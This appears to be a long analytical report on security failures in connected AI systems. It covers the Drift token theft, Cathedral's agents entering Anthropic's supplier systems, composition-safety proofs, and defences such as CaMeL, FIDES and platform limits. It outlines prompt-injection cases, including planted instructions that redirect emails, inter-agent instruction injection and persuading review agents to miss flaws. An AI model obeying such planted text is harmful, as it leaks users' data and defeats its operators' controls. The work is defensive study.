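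After the breach, Cloudflare began replacing the credentials for its outside connections every week. This limits how long a thief can use stolen credentials, but the attackers copied the tickets less than five days after first entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account. Replacing credentials also fails if the thief is still inside the supplier's systems, because the supplier receives the new ones too.

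Revocation cancels a token before it expires. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens at the same time. This was quick to do, but it came 12 days after the theft began and three days after Cloudflare had lost its tickets. Cloudflare learned of the problem only on 23 August, as did Workday, which makes software for personnel and finance departments.

Salesloft could not cancel every key, because some customers had connected Drift to other applications with API keys they managed themselves. Those customers had to revoke the keys in each application. Revoking keys also could not recover the copied data. Any password or key in a stolen ticket kept working until its owner replaced it. That owner might be a customer of a company that used Drift and have no relationship with Salesloft.

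Disconnecting software also interrupts the work that depends on it. Drift was offline for 11 days. As a precaution, Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main product, although nobody had found malicious activity in it. Customers could still use the product, but they couldn't import records from Salesforce or see current sales forecasts. A company may hesitate to cut a connection on suspicion if its sales staff rely on it every day.

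Limiting which internet addresses can connect also stopped the attackers, even though they had a valid token. They tried a stolen Drift token on the Salesforce account of Okta, a company that sells login software, but failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved addresses, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident*. Salesloft publishes the addresses that Drift uses, so other customers could have set the same limit. It would have been less useful if the attackers had sent their requests from Drift's own servers, which may have been possible because they had already entered Drift's cloud account.

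Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports a later theft of the same kind, which began in late October 2025. Attackers broke into Gainsight, another business application, and used its tokens to enter an undisclosed number of Salesforce accounts. Okta was also a Gainsight customer and again lost nothing.

A customer's exposure can also grow after it has approved a product. Between February and May 2026, Salesloft added three suppliers that process data for its services, which include Drift. One of the suppliers, Ada, makes chatbots. Customers received notice, but a company that had carefully reviewed Drift in 2025 would have to check again to know who now handles its data.

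### Cathedral's agents inside Anthropic

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems. Anthropic runs a programme that invites outsiders to find and report flaws in its systems. Cathedral says its agents found a way in within 12 hours, through sales and administration software that Anthropic buys from other companies.

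The *Washington Post* broke the story after seeing a draft of Cathedral's report. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models, according to a Chinese summary of the story, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems. These held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, its AI systems' code or its model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model).

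Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral argues in its draft that ordinary weaknesses in business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations, and calls its findings a warning to American companies. Anthropic replies that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke some of the programme's rules and did not fully disclose what it had done inside the systems. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible.

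Anthropic also says that Cathedral spent days trying to break into its own software before turning to the suppliers' tools. This is consistent with Cathedral's figure of 12 hours if that covers only the successful route. It also suggests that the suppliers' software was easier to break into.

An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) said the company's monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. The word "some" leaves open how much the monitoring missed. Anthropic has found no evidence that anyone else used the flaws. It disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed repairs.

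Both companies have an interest in how people see the incident, because Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, and Anthropic's customers trust it with their data. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at the *Post*'s request. He said that Cathedral had found a significant problem, that connected outside applications are a difficult risk for every company, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His assessment seems fair. The agents did not reach Anthropic's most valuable secrets, but salary details matter to employees, and internal messages about advanced models could help a competitor.

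Nobody has publicly named the suppliers or the flaws, as Chowdhary (2026) notes in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether stolen tokens or excessive permissions played a part. The published accounts don't mention anyone deceiving a model at Anthropic. The AI agents in this case were the intruders, and they contributed by quickly finding flaws in conventional software.

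### Other intrusions in 2026

In April 2026 outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they used the credentials of someone who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Details from an earlier data breach at the AI company Mercor helped them locate the model. Anthropic said it had no indication of activity beyond the contractor's systems.

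Here, as in the Drift breach, outsiders got in through a supplier's access, but they used a person's credentials, not a token issued to an application. 凤凰网 also mentions that hackers broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with help from Claude. It does not say whether they entered through connected software, so the case is evidence that attackers use AI, but not that they exploit an AI product's connections.

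### Prompt injection by criminals

The evidence that criminals have harmed companies through prompt injection is much weaker than the evidence of token theft. The Moltbook posts aimed at AI readers were real attempts to influence other people's agents, but they are not evidence of harm.

Researchers found most of the flaws in connected assistants before any known attack. Criminals did exploit Grok on X, but they did not use hidden instructions. None of these cases has a confirmed victim of prompt injection.

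Counts of detected attempts would be an unreliable measure of harm. Only about 3% of attempts succeeded in the public competition described earlier, so a security company that counted every attempt would greatly overstate the number of successful attacks. It would also miss attacks that its software failed to recognise. An affected company could provide better evidence by tracing planted text to a specific action and loss, much as Cloudflare traced the theft of its tickets.

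An attack through a hijacked assistant may be harder to trace. In the Drift breach, the attackers connected from addresses that Drift did not use, so Salesloft could tell customers to treat those connections as suspect. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from leftover logs even though the attackers had deleted the record of their export. A hijacked assistant uses its own token from its usual address, so Okta's restriction would not block it. To recognise the attack, an investigator would need a record of what the model had read as well as what it did.

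## A proof that safe parts can make an unsafe whole

The Drift attackers needed only a stolen token, but most of the earlier failures required several conditions at once. Zenity's customer-service agent leaked data because it could read a stranger's email, look up customer records and send messages. Removing any one of these abilities would have prevented the leak. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026) formalizes this pattern by proving that two sets of abilities can each be safe while their combination is not.

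### Capabilities, rules and closure

Spera calls each ability, such as transcribing speech or querying a database, a capability. A rule lists some capabilities as preconditions and others as results. It adds the results to what the system can do only when all the preconditions are present.

The closure of a set of capabilities is the set itself plus everything the system can reach from it by applying the rules until they add nothing new. A rule applies once all its preconditions are present, including any that earlier rules added. Some capabilities are forbidden, such as exporting the whole customer database. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

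The proof needs only three capabilities, u1, u2 and f, where f is forbidden. Its one rule is that u1 and u2 together give f.

- With u1 alone, the rule cannot fire because u2 is missing. The closure is {u1}, so u1 is safe.
- With u2 alone, u1 is missing. The closure is {u2}, so u2 is safe.
- With both, the rule fires. The closure is {u1, u2, f}, which contains f, so the combination is unsafe.

One example is enough, because the theorem is only that such sets exist.

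The failure depends on the rule having more than one precondition. If every rule had just one, a forbidden capability would derive, rule by rule, from a single starting capability. That capability would belong to one of the two original sets, so that set would already have been unsafe.

### The three powers of the support desk

The support desk described earlier can read outsiders' text, read private records and send messages out. The forbidden outcome is that a stranger obtains a customer's record by asking for it. The rule that produces this outcome applies only when the system has all three abilities.

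| Powers present | Can a stranger obtain a customer's record? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' text and private records | No | Nothing leaves the company |
| Outsiders' text and outgoing messages | No | There are no records to send |
| Private records and outgoing messages | No | The stranger has no way to ask |
| All three | Yes | The stranger asks, and the desk looks up the record and sends it |

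Every pair is safe, so a company could test all the pairs and still miss the leak. Spera calls a set like this a minimal unsafe set, meaning it is unsafe but removing any one member makes it safe. A system is unsafe exactly when its capabilities include a minimal unsafe set.

Spera (2026) points out in *Capability Safety as Datalog* that adding a capability can never make a system safer in this framework. This makes safeguards awkward to describe. For example, an employee who approves each email makes the support desk safer, so a designer can't count approval as an extra capability and has to replace "sending messages" with the weaker capability "sending messages after approval".

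### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Nine months before the theorem, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warned against giving an agent all three of these powers, the combination that made EchoLeak possible. Software vendors had fixed most of the leaks Willison collected by blocking the route by which data escaped. But they can't do this for users who combine tools from different sources, so Willison advises those users to avoid combining all three.

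The number of tools is a poor guide to the danger, because a single tool can have all three powers. GitHub's official connector for AI agents could read issues written by strangers, open private projects and publish changes.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
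- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act alone. A person must approve its actions, or the designer must provide another reliable check.

The main addition is the ability to change something. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only the theft of data. It would not cover Tenable's travel agent cutting the price of a trip to zero, because no data had to leave the company.

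Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, which could comply by reading mail only from trusted senders, working without private data, or restricting what it sends. Under the third option, it would send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. A support desk has to accept mail from strangers and often needs customer records to answer it, so checking drafts is the most practical option. Meta admits that people may approve a warning without reading it.

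Both rules can be too strict. Suppose the support desk adopted the fix suggested earlier and limited the lookup connector to the verified sender's record. The desk would still have all three powers, but a stranger could not use it to get anyone else's data. Meta's exception for reliable checks might allow this design, but the trifecta has no such exception.

They can also be too lax. Meta's diagram marked as safe the combination of untrustworthy input and the ability to change things. Willison, posting on a forum as simonw (2025), objected that this pair can do harm even without access to private data. For example, an agent could send spam in the company's name. Gemini's false security warning in Gmail required even less, since the model only had to read a stranger's email and show a summary. Meta says its rule does not cover spam, misinformation in an agent's answer or an agent's own mistakes.

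The Rule of Two leaves a more serious gap if a designer applies it to one agent at a time. In the support desk, model A has only the first property, because it reads strangers' emails and writes summaries. Model B has the other two, and a designer might trust the summary it receives because the company's own model wrote it. Each model would then pass, even though the chain has all three properties. Starting a new session does not solve this if the planted text survives in a file or the agent's memory. The designer has to count the properties of the whole chain and treat anything derived from a stranger's text as untrustworthy.

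The best argument for such blunt rules is that filters have done badly against determined attackers. Willison describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

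### What the 900 traces measure

Spera also measured how common rules with several preconditions are, using 900 traces (records of the tools used in a task) from two public benchmarks, ToolBench G3 and TaskBench. In 42.6% of the traces (95% interval 39.4% to 45.8%), at least one step needed two or more capabilities together.

This figure measures joint dependencies, most of which are probably harmless. In Spera's example, a travel assistant needs both a flight search and a hotel search to find the best combined price. The study did not count how often a combination led to something forbidden.

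The interval understates the uncertainty in the figure, even as a measure of joint dependencies. The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench, so a different mix of tasks would have given a different average. A program identified the dependencies in ToolBench, and people checked only a tenth of its traces. Spera plans to repeat the study on two more benchmarks.

In traces where tools took different times to respond, a simple workflow planner started a step too early in 38.2% of the cases with joint dependencies. These are scheduling errors, but Spera's Datalog paper treats each one as two safe sets together reaching something forbidden. It also describes the traces as customer sessions at a telecoms company. The original study supports neither description.

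Spera works for the company Minerva CQ and lists a provisional patent on the paper's methods. A companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026), estimates that the approach could be worth $20.7 million a year to a large telecoms company. Spera labels this a projection, and more than half of it depends on untested assumptions about customer retention. The commercial interest is a reason to read the figures carefully, but it does not weaken the proof, which any reader can check.

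*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the danger by studying skills, add-ons that give an AI assistant new abilities, from a public registry called ClawHub. A program labelled each skill with up to eight capabilities and looked for ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data over the network. Of 1,520 skills, 651 contained no forbidden combination by themselves. These 651 form 211,575 pairs, of which 47,075 (22.25%) had a forbidden combination once both skills were installed.

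Most of these were false alarms. A person checked 200 of the flagged combinations with help from two language models, and the researchers estimate from the results that 18.2% of all those flagged are real risks (95% interval 11.3% to 27.4%). That is very roughly 4% of all pairs, or about 8,600 pairs that a check of individual skills would miss.

When researchers gave six models the same harmful request with different skills installed, the models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a risky pair and in 17 of 18 with no skills at all, so installing a risky pair does not make a model misbehave. The connections determine what a system could do, but whether it does it depends heavily on the request and the choice of model.

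### Older results from logic and computer security

The rules are Horn clauses, statements that if several things are all true, something else is true too. As Spera acknowledges, logicians have long known that combining two sets of facts can lead to conclusions that neither set supports alone. Spera's contribution is to apply this to the capabilities of AI agents.

Computer security researchers also had a version of this result. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) studied a property that holds when nothing done with secret data can change what unauthorised users see. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) summarises McCullough's result as showing that two systems judged secure can form an insecure one when connected. Spera's paper does not cite this work, and its claim to the first formal proof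 holds only for the narrower setting of capabilities.

McCullough's systems fail for a different reason from Spera's. The cause is feedback, where each system's output can affect the other's input. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition without feedback, and they found a way to preserve it with feedback.

That result doesn't make the support desk safe, because the desk can leak private data in a single pass from email to reply. Noninterference would forbid private records from affecting any message to an outsider, but the support desk exists to tell customers what their records contain. Its designers need a weaker rule that lets each customer receive only their own data.

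The older work also explains why a leak can be hard to detect in a test. McLean (1996), in *A general theory of composition for a class of “possibilistic” properties*, notes that information-flow properties fall outside the standard theory of how program properties combine. A tester can often recognise a crash from one run, but to establish that a secret affected a message, the tester may also need to know what the message would have been with a different secret.

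### Knowing the rules

Checking a combination is fast once someone has written down all the rules. For n capabilities and m rules with at most k preconditions each, the time grows in proportion to n + m × k. Spera's telecoms example has 12 capabilities and six rules with at most two preconditions each, which gives 12 + 6 × 2 = 24 steps. The Datalog paper proves that the framework is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a database query language, so developers can use existing methods to update the check when a rule changes.

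Still, it is easy to misjudge even a small system with known rules, as Spera's telecoms example shows. Three of its rules are:

- An agent that can classify a customer's request can read billing history.
- An agent that can also look up the customer can read payment history.
- An agent that can read both histories can export accounts in bulk, which is forbidden.

Spera treats the company's billing agent as safe and expects danger only when a payment agent joins it. But the billing agent can classify requests and look up customers, so it can use the three rules to reach the forbidden export on its own. Spera's check missed this because it examined the agent's starting capabilities instead of their closure.

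The main theorem is correct, but at least one of the paper's other theorems is wrong. Spera claims that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is computationally hard. A program can check this by computing the closure of the whole set and then the closure with each member left out in turn, which takes 11 quick computations for a set of ten capabilities. Listing every minimal unsafe set can be much harder, because there may be enormously many.

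Real companies also have to work without being given the rules. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a safeguard that relies on written descriptions of what each tool can do. It blocked every attack when experts had written the descriptions, but only 27.3% of attacks when the descriptions were naive. Earlier cases depended on similar gaps in knowledge. Microsoft's list of permitted sites included services that would fetch material from any address, and many ServiceNow administrators did not know that agents could recruit one another.

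A complete list of rules may be impossible for agents that can write and run their own programs. Franco and Gershenson prove that no algorithm can predict, for every such agent, whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. They imagine an agent that runs a harmless program and starts a dangerous one only if the first finishes. Predicting whether this agent is safe means predicting whether the first program will finish. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs.

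With limits on memory and running time, prediction becomes possible in principle, but no known method is fast in every case. These results concern agents in general, so a company can still verify a particular agent, especially one that can choose only from a short list of fixed actions.

### Certifying a combination with contracts

The theorem allows many safe combinations, and engineers can certify some of them by assume-guarantee reasoning. They give each component a contract that states an assumption about what its surroundings will supply and a guarantee about what the component will do if the assumption holds. They then check that each assumption follows from other components' guarantees or from something already established, without circular reasoning.

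*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies contracts to agents' tool calls. In one example, the contract for an agent that issues refunds has the assumption that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the guarantee that the agent refunds no more than the authorised amount. *Soteria* (2026) similarly gives every tool a condition on its inputs and another on its results.

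Three contracts would prevent the leak in the support desk.

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The customer's login is genuine | It attaches the customer's identity to the run, where no model can change it |
| Lookup connector | The attached identity is correct | It returns only that customer's record |
| Mail connector | The attached identity is correct | It sends mail only to that customer's registered address |

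If these contracts hold and private data has no other way into the run, such as through a memory of earlier conversations, one customer's record can't reach another customer. The contracts assume nothing about the two models, so this result holds even if a stranger's email completely misleads model B. But the contracts don't ensure that the reply is accurate, and they fail if someone has stolen the customer's login.

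Spera's claim that better component design cannot fix this kind of failure is too strong. The new lookup connector is a better component than the old one, and it helps prevent the leak because its designer knew what the whole chain required.

Contracts for the models themselves are much harder to write. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for verifying agents, found no general way to verify arbitrary arrangements of several agents. It describes contracts for language models as an open challenge because the models' outputs vary from run to run. A company also has to recheck its contracts whenever somebody adds a connector, and adding one may take only a few clicks on a no-code platform.

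### How many combinations 20 connectors make

Without contracts, a company has to rely more on testing combinations, and their number grows quickly with each connector it adds. Twenty connectors form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. One more connector adds 20 pairs and 190 triples.

A single attack on each triple would reveal little. In the public competition described earlier, attacks on the most robust model succeeded 0.5% of the time. At that rate, if attempts are independent, a tester needs about 600 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Repeating this for all 1,140 triples would take more than 680,000 attempts.

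Computing the closure avoids most of this work. In Spera's framework, every subset of a safe set is also safe, so if a check of all 20 connectors together finds nothing forbidden, it covers the more than one million possible selections of them. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a review of security incidents involving AI agents, likewise recommends testing what an agent's tools can reach together instead of only listing the tools. But the closure check is only as reliable as its list of rules, so a company would still need some tests of the running system.

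Checks can begin with the sets of connectors that combine all three powers. Suppose six of the 20 connectors bring in outsiders' text, five others read private records, four others send messages and the rest do none of these. Then only 120 of the 1,140 triples (6 × 5 × 4) combine all three powers. Real connectors are rarely so specialised. A mail connector that can read strangers' messages and send replies needs only one other connector, such as a customer database, to complete the dangerous set.

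## CaMeL and other controls on which data may reach which action

The support desk needs all three of its powers, but its designer can still restrict how they combine. Information-flow control does this by enforcing rules outside the model about which data may influence which action or reach which recipient. It assumes that planted instructions will sometimes fool a model, because attackers have repeatedly adapted to defeat filters and model training.

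The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025.

### How CaMeL carries out a request

CaMeL improves on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison invented in 2023. Willison (2025) explains both designs in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In the dual LLM pattern, a privileged model reads only the user's request and decides which tools to use, while a quarantined model reads emails and documents but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by name, such as "email summary 1", and never sees their contents.

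The CaMeL paper identifies a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model makes a sensible plan, but the quarantined model has to find the address in the notes. If an outsider has tampered with them, the quarantined model may return the outsider's address instead, and the assistant will send the document there while following its plan exactly.

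CaMeL closes the gap by tracking where each value came from. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It tags each value with information such as its source and who may read it, and a value computed from other values inherits their tags. The interpreter checks the tags against a policy before each tool call. Bob's address would inherit the notes' untrusted tag, so a policy could stop the email or ask the user to confirm the address.

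### The support desk under CaMeL

CaMeL starts from a trusted user's request, but the support desk starts from an email that anyone could have written. The company's standing instruction would have to serve as the trusted request. A run could then go like this:

1. The privileged model reads the standing instruction and writes a program to summarise the email, look up the customer, draft a reply and send it to the sender.
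2. The interpreter fetches the email and tags its text as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model writes a summary, which inherits the tag.
4. The lookup connector fetches the record of the customer named in the summary. The interpreter tags it as readable only by that customer and the company's staff.
5. The quarantined model drafts a reply, which inherits the tags of both the summary and the record.
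6. Before the mail connector sends the reply, a policy checks that the recipient may read everything in it.

If a stranger asks for another customer's details, the first five steps run, but the policy blocks the outgoing email because the stranger is not among the record's permitted readers. The policy blocks it even if the stranger's message fooled the quarantined model. If the stranger asks for a copy of the whole database, the request has no effect because the program has no step that exports the database.

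The fixed plan alone would not have stopped the first request, since looking up a record and sending an email are the desk's normal work. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked example of this weakness. Its agent separates the two models but has no tags, and the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply that the agent then sends as planned.

Like the contracts described earlier, the policy depends on reliably identifying the customer. It would also block a genuine customer who wrote from a new address, so an employee would have to handle that email.

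### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL makes two guarantees. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the first control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted text cannot add an action to the plan, though it can still influence which planned branch the program takes. The second is that every tool call obeys the policies, so it protects only what somebody has written a policy for.

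Neither part ensures that the content is true. A customer could get the quarantined model to state in its summary that the company had already promised a refund, and the reply might then confirm the promise. The policy would allow the email because the desk would have taken only planned actions and revealed nobody's data.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports this limit in its own agent. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described there, but an attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. CaMeL's developers had met the same case and considered it outside the threats their system addresses. A policy could forbid any payment based on the file, but then the agent could not do what the user asked.

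Tags can also miss information that leaks through a program's choices. If a program sends one message when a secret answer is yes and another when it is no, anyone who sees the message learns the answer, even if the message does not contain it. CaMeL tracks many such choices, but Garby and colleagues found cases that its interpreter missed. In one, a value stayed the same because the program skipped a step, which can reveal as much as a change. They designed a programming language, LLMbda, with a computer-checked proof that rules out this kind of error.

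### What CaMeL achieves on AgentDojo, and what it costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack applications. Some of the data in these applications contains planted instructions. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, using two models. The table excludes attacked runs that did not finish.

| CaMeL's policies | Ordinary tasks completed with GPT-5.2 | Ordinary tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
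|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
| On | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 |

Separating the two models therefore stopped nearly all the attacks before any policy applied. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed an action that would never appear in the plan. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. They may still be worth using for the support desk, which depends on them much more than most of these tasks do because its normal plan contains everything an attacker needs. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 16 different tasks.

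Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL with no policies. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 but never on GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score may only mean that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. If so, AgentDojo can no longer measure how much CaMeL would help the strongest models against a determined attacker.

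Developers of competing defences report that CaMeL completes fewer tasks, runs more slowly and uses more tokens than their own systems. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) measured 26.6 seconds per task for CaMeL and 4.3 for its own system. In *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens, nearly twice as many as AgentSys.

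These researchers had an interest in making CaMeL's drawbacks look large. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, which one of CaMeL's developers co-wrote, also reports a substantial loss. On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The tests used no policies, and adding them would probably have increased the loss. Most failures happened because the model had to write its program before seeing any data, so the program could not add a step when a result showed that the task needed one.

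A different design may protect the agent while letting it complete more tasks. The agent that Garby and colleagues built completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. While planning, before it reads any untrusted data, this agent can make an exception that allows a particular untrusted value to be used in a sensitive action. An outsider therefore cannot use that data to ask for an exception. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both with the replaced payment file, because the agent had made an exception for the file's contents.

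### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, and its guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL without policies. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside address.

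The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the planted text as untrusted data, and it did not affect their plans. But the orchestrator then included the summary in its instruction to the notification agent, which treated the whole instruction as a trusted request and so added the outside email to its plan. A support desk that pastes model A's summary into model B's prompt has the same weakness.

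This composition failure occurred inside the defence itself. Each agent followed a plan based on the request it had received as trusted, but the system as a whole did not follow a plan based on the user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that in any system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data change an agent's plan. The proof assumes that users can ask the agents to pass any tool's result to any other tool or agent.

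The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data and its tags. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool, so the notification agent's planner would never see the summary. With this change, none of the 4,745 attacks across the five models succeeded, but task completion on the maintenance benchmark fell by another 3.2 points on average. The repair covers only agents under one orchestrator, so it would not cover assistants that exchange files or share a memory, which is how some self-copying prompts spread.

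### FIDES, which can plan as it goes

Microsoft's FIDES also tracks data with labels, but it does not need a complete plan in advance. It gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). Data derived from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels.

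The labels can prevent mistakes as well as attacks. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an assistant to answer some emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who would like to know the figures but is not allowed to see them yet. If the assistant reads both emails before it replies to Marco, the people who may read the reply are:

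{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The assistant therefore cannot send the reply to Marco without asking Alex.

FIDES chooses each action after getting the result of the previous one. When a tool returns untrusted data, it stores the data and shows the planning model only a name for it. If the plan depends on what the data contains, a quarantined model can read it and answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. The planner then receives an answer to whether an email requests a meeting, for example, but not the email itself. An outsider may be able to make the answer wrong, but a yes or no cannot contain an instruction.

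Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but without the restricted answers. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies off and none with them on. Adding the policies to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, but reduced the share of tasks it completed from about 84% to about 42%, averaged over the four applications. FIDES completed about 50%.

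The labelling method probably helped the defence. It marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company has no such list of future attacks. If the company wrongly marks a field as trusted, the policies will not stop instructions planted there. Even with correct labels, instructions in an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary.

### Six designs for narrower agents

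In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current models. They recommend limiting what agents can do so that any untrusted text they read cannot trigger a harmful action. Their six patterns achieve this to different degrees.

| Pattern | How it works | What an outsider may still be able to do |
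|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and does not see the results | Get it to choose the wrong action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its actions before reading untrusted data | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about one document |
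| Dual LLM | One model plans and another, without tools, reads untrusted data | Falsify a value that the plan uses |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the search made before the deletion |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector or context minimisation for a customer-service chatbot. A support desk using the action selector might send a customer a link to their last order or directions for changing a password. The model could not put another customer's details in a reply, because it would not write replies. It also could not answer unusual questions, but the company could pass those to employees. The action selector may suit a small company better than CaMeL, because a short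 list of actions is much easier to check than a set of policies.

### Limits that the workflow platform enforces

A company can also restrict an automation through the platform that runs it, without tracking each piece of data. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested such limits on AI agents that review code changes outsiders propose on GitHub. They ran real workflows in temporary projects because simulations can miss details such as where the platform stores its access token. Of 14 attacks that worked on GitHub, AgentDojo's simulation classified ten as failures.

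The researchers tried each limit against nine attacks and five ordinary reviews.

| Limit | Ordinary reviews that still worked | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Do not leave the access token among the project's files | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove files that the agent may load as instructions | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
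| Let the agent comment but not approve or merge changes | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| The first three limits together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| The first three, and review only trusted authors' changes | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

The first limit takes one line in a settings file and had no drawbacks in these tests, so there is little reason not to use it. The third addresses misplaced trust in certain files, which the AI tools load as the project's own instructions even though an outsider's proposed change can include them. Six of the nine models followed at least one attack from a file after ignoring the same attack in the description of the change. Placing the outsider's words in the file gave them more authority, much as the orchestrator's instruction did in the CaMeL experiment.

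Platform limits worked best against credential theft. Four of the nine attacks instead persuaded the agent to overlook a flaw in the code. Removing the agent's tools does not prevent this, because it needs no tool to leave a flaw out of its review. Blocking the agent from merging code limits the damage, but a person who trusts the review may still accept the flawed code.

Reviewing only trusted authors' changes stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders, whom the system refused to serve. A support desk cannot refuse outsiders in this way. Isbarov and colleagues also ran each attack only five times, and an attack that fails five times could still have a success rate of up to 43%.

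### The limits of human approval

When a policy blocks something the user may want, these systems often ask a person to decide. ServiceNow's supervised mode and Meta's Rule of Two also rely on human approval. Isbarov and colleagues did not count approval as a defence for automated reviews, because refusing it stops the review and granting it exposes the agent to the same attacks.

People often approve actions they should refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants approved or refused an agent's actions one at a time. When a prompt showed them an action that went beyond the task, they approved it in 96 of 238 cases (40.3%).

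People become less careful about approving actions when they are asked repeatedly. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, identify this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

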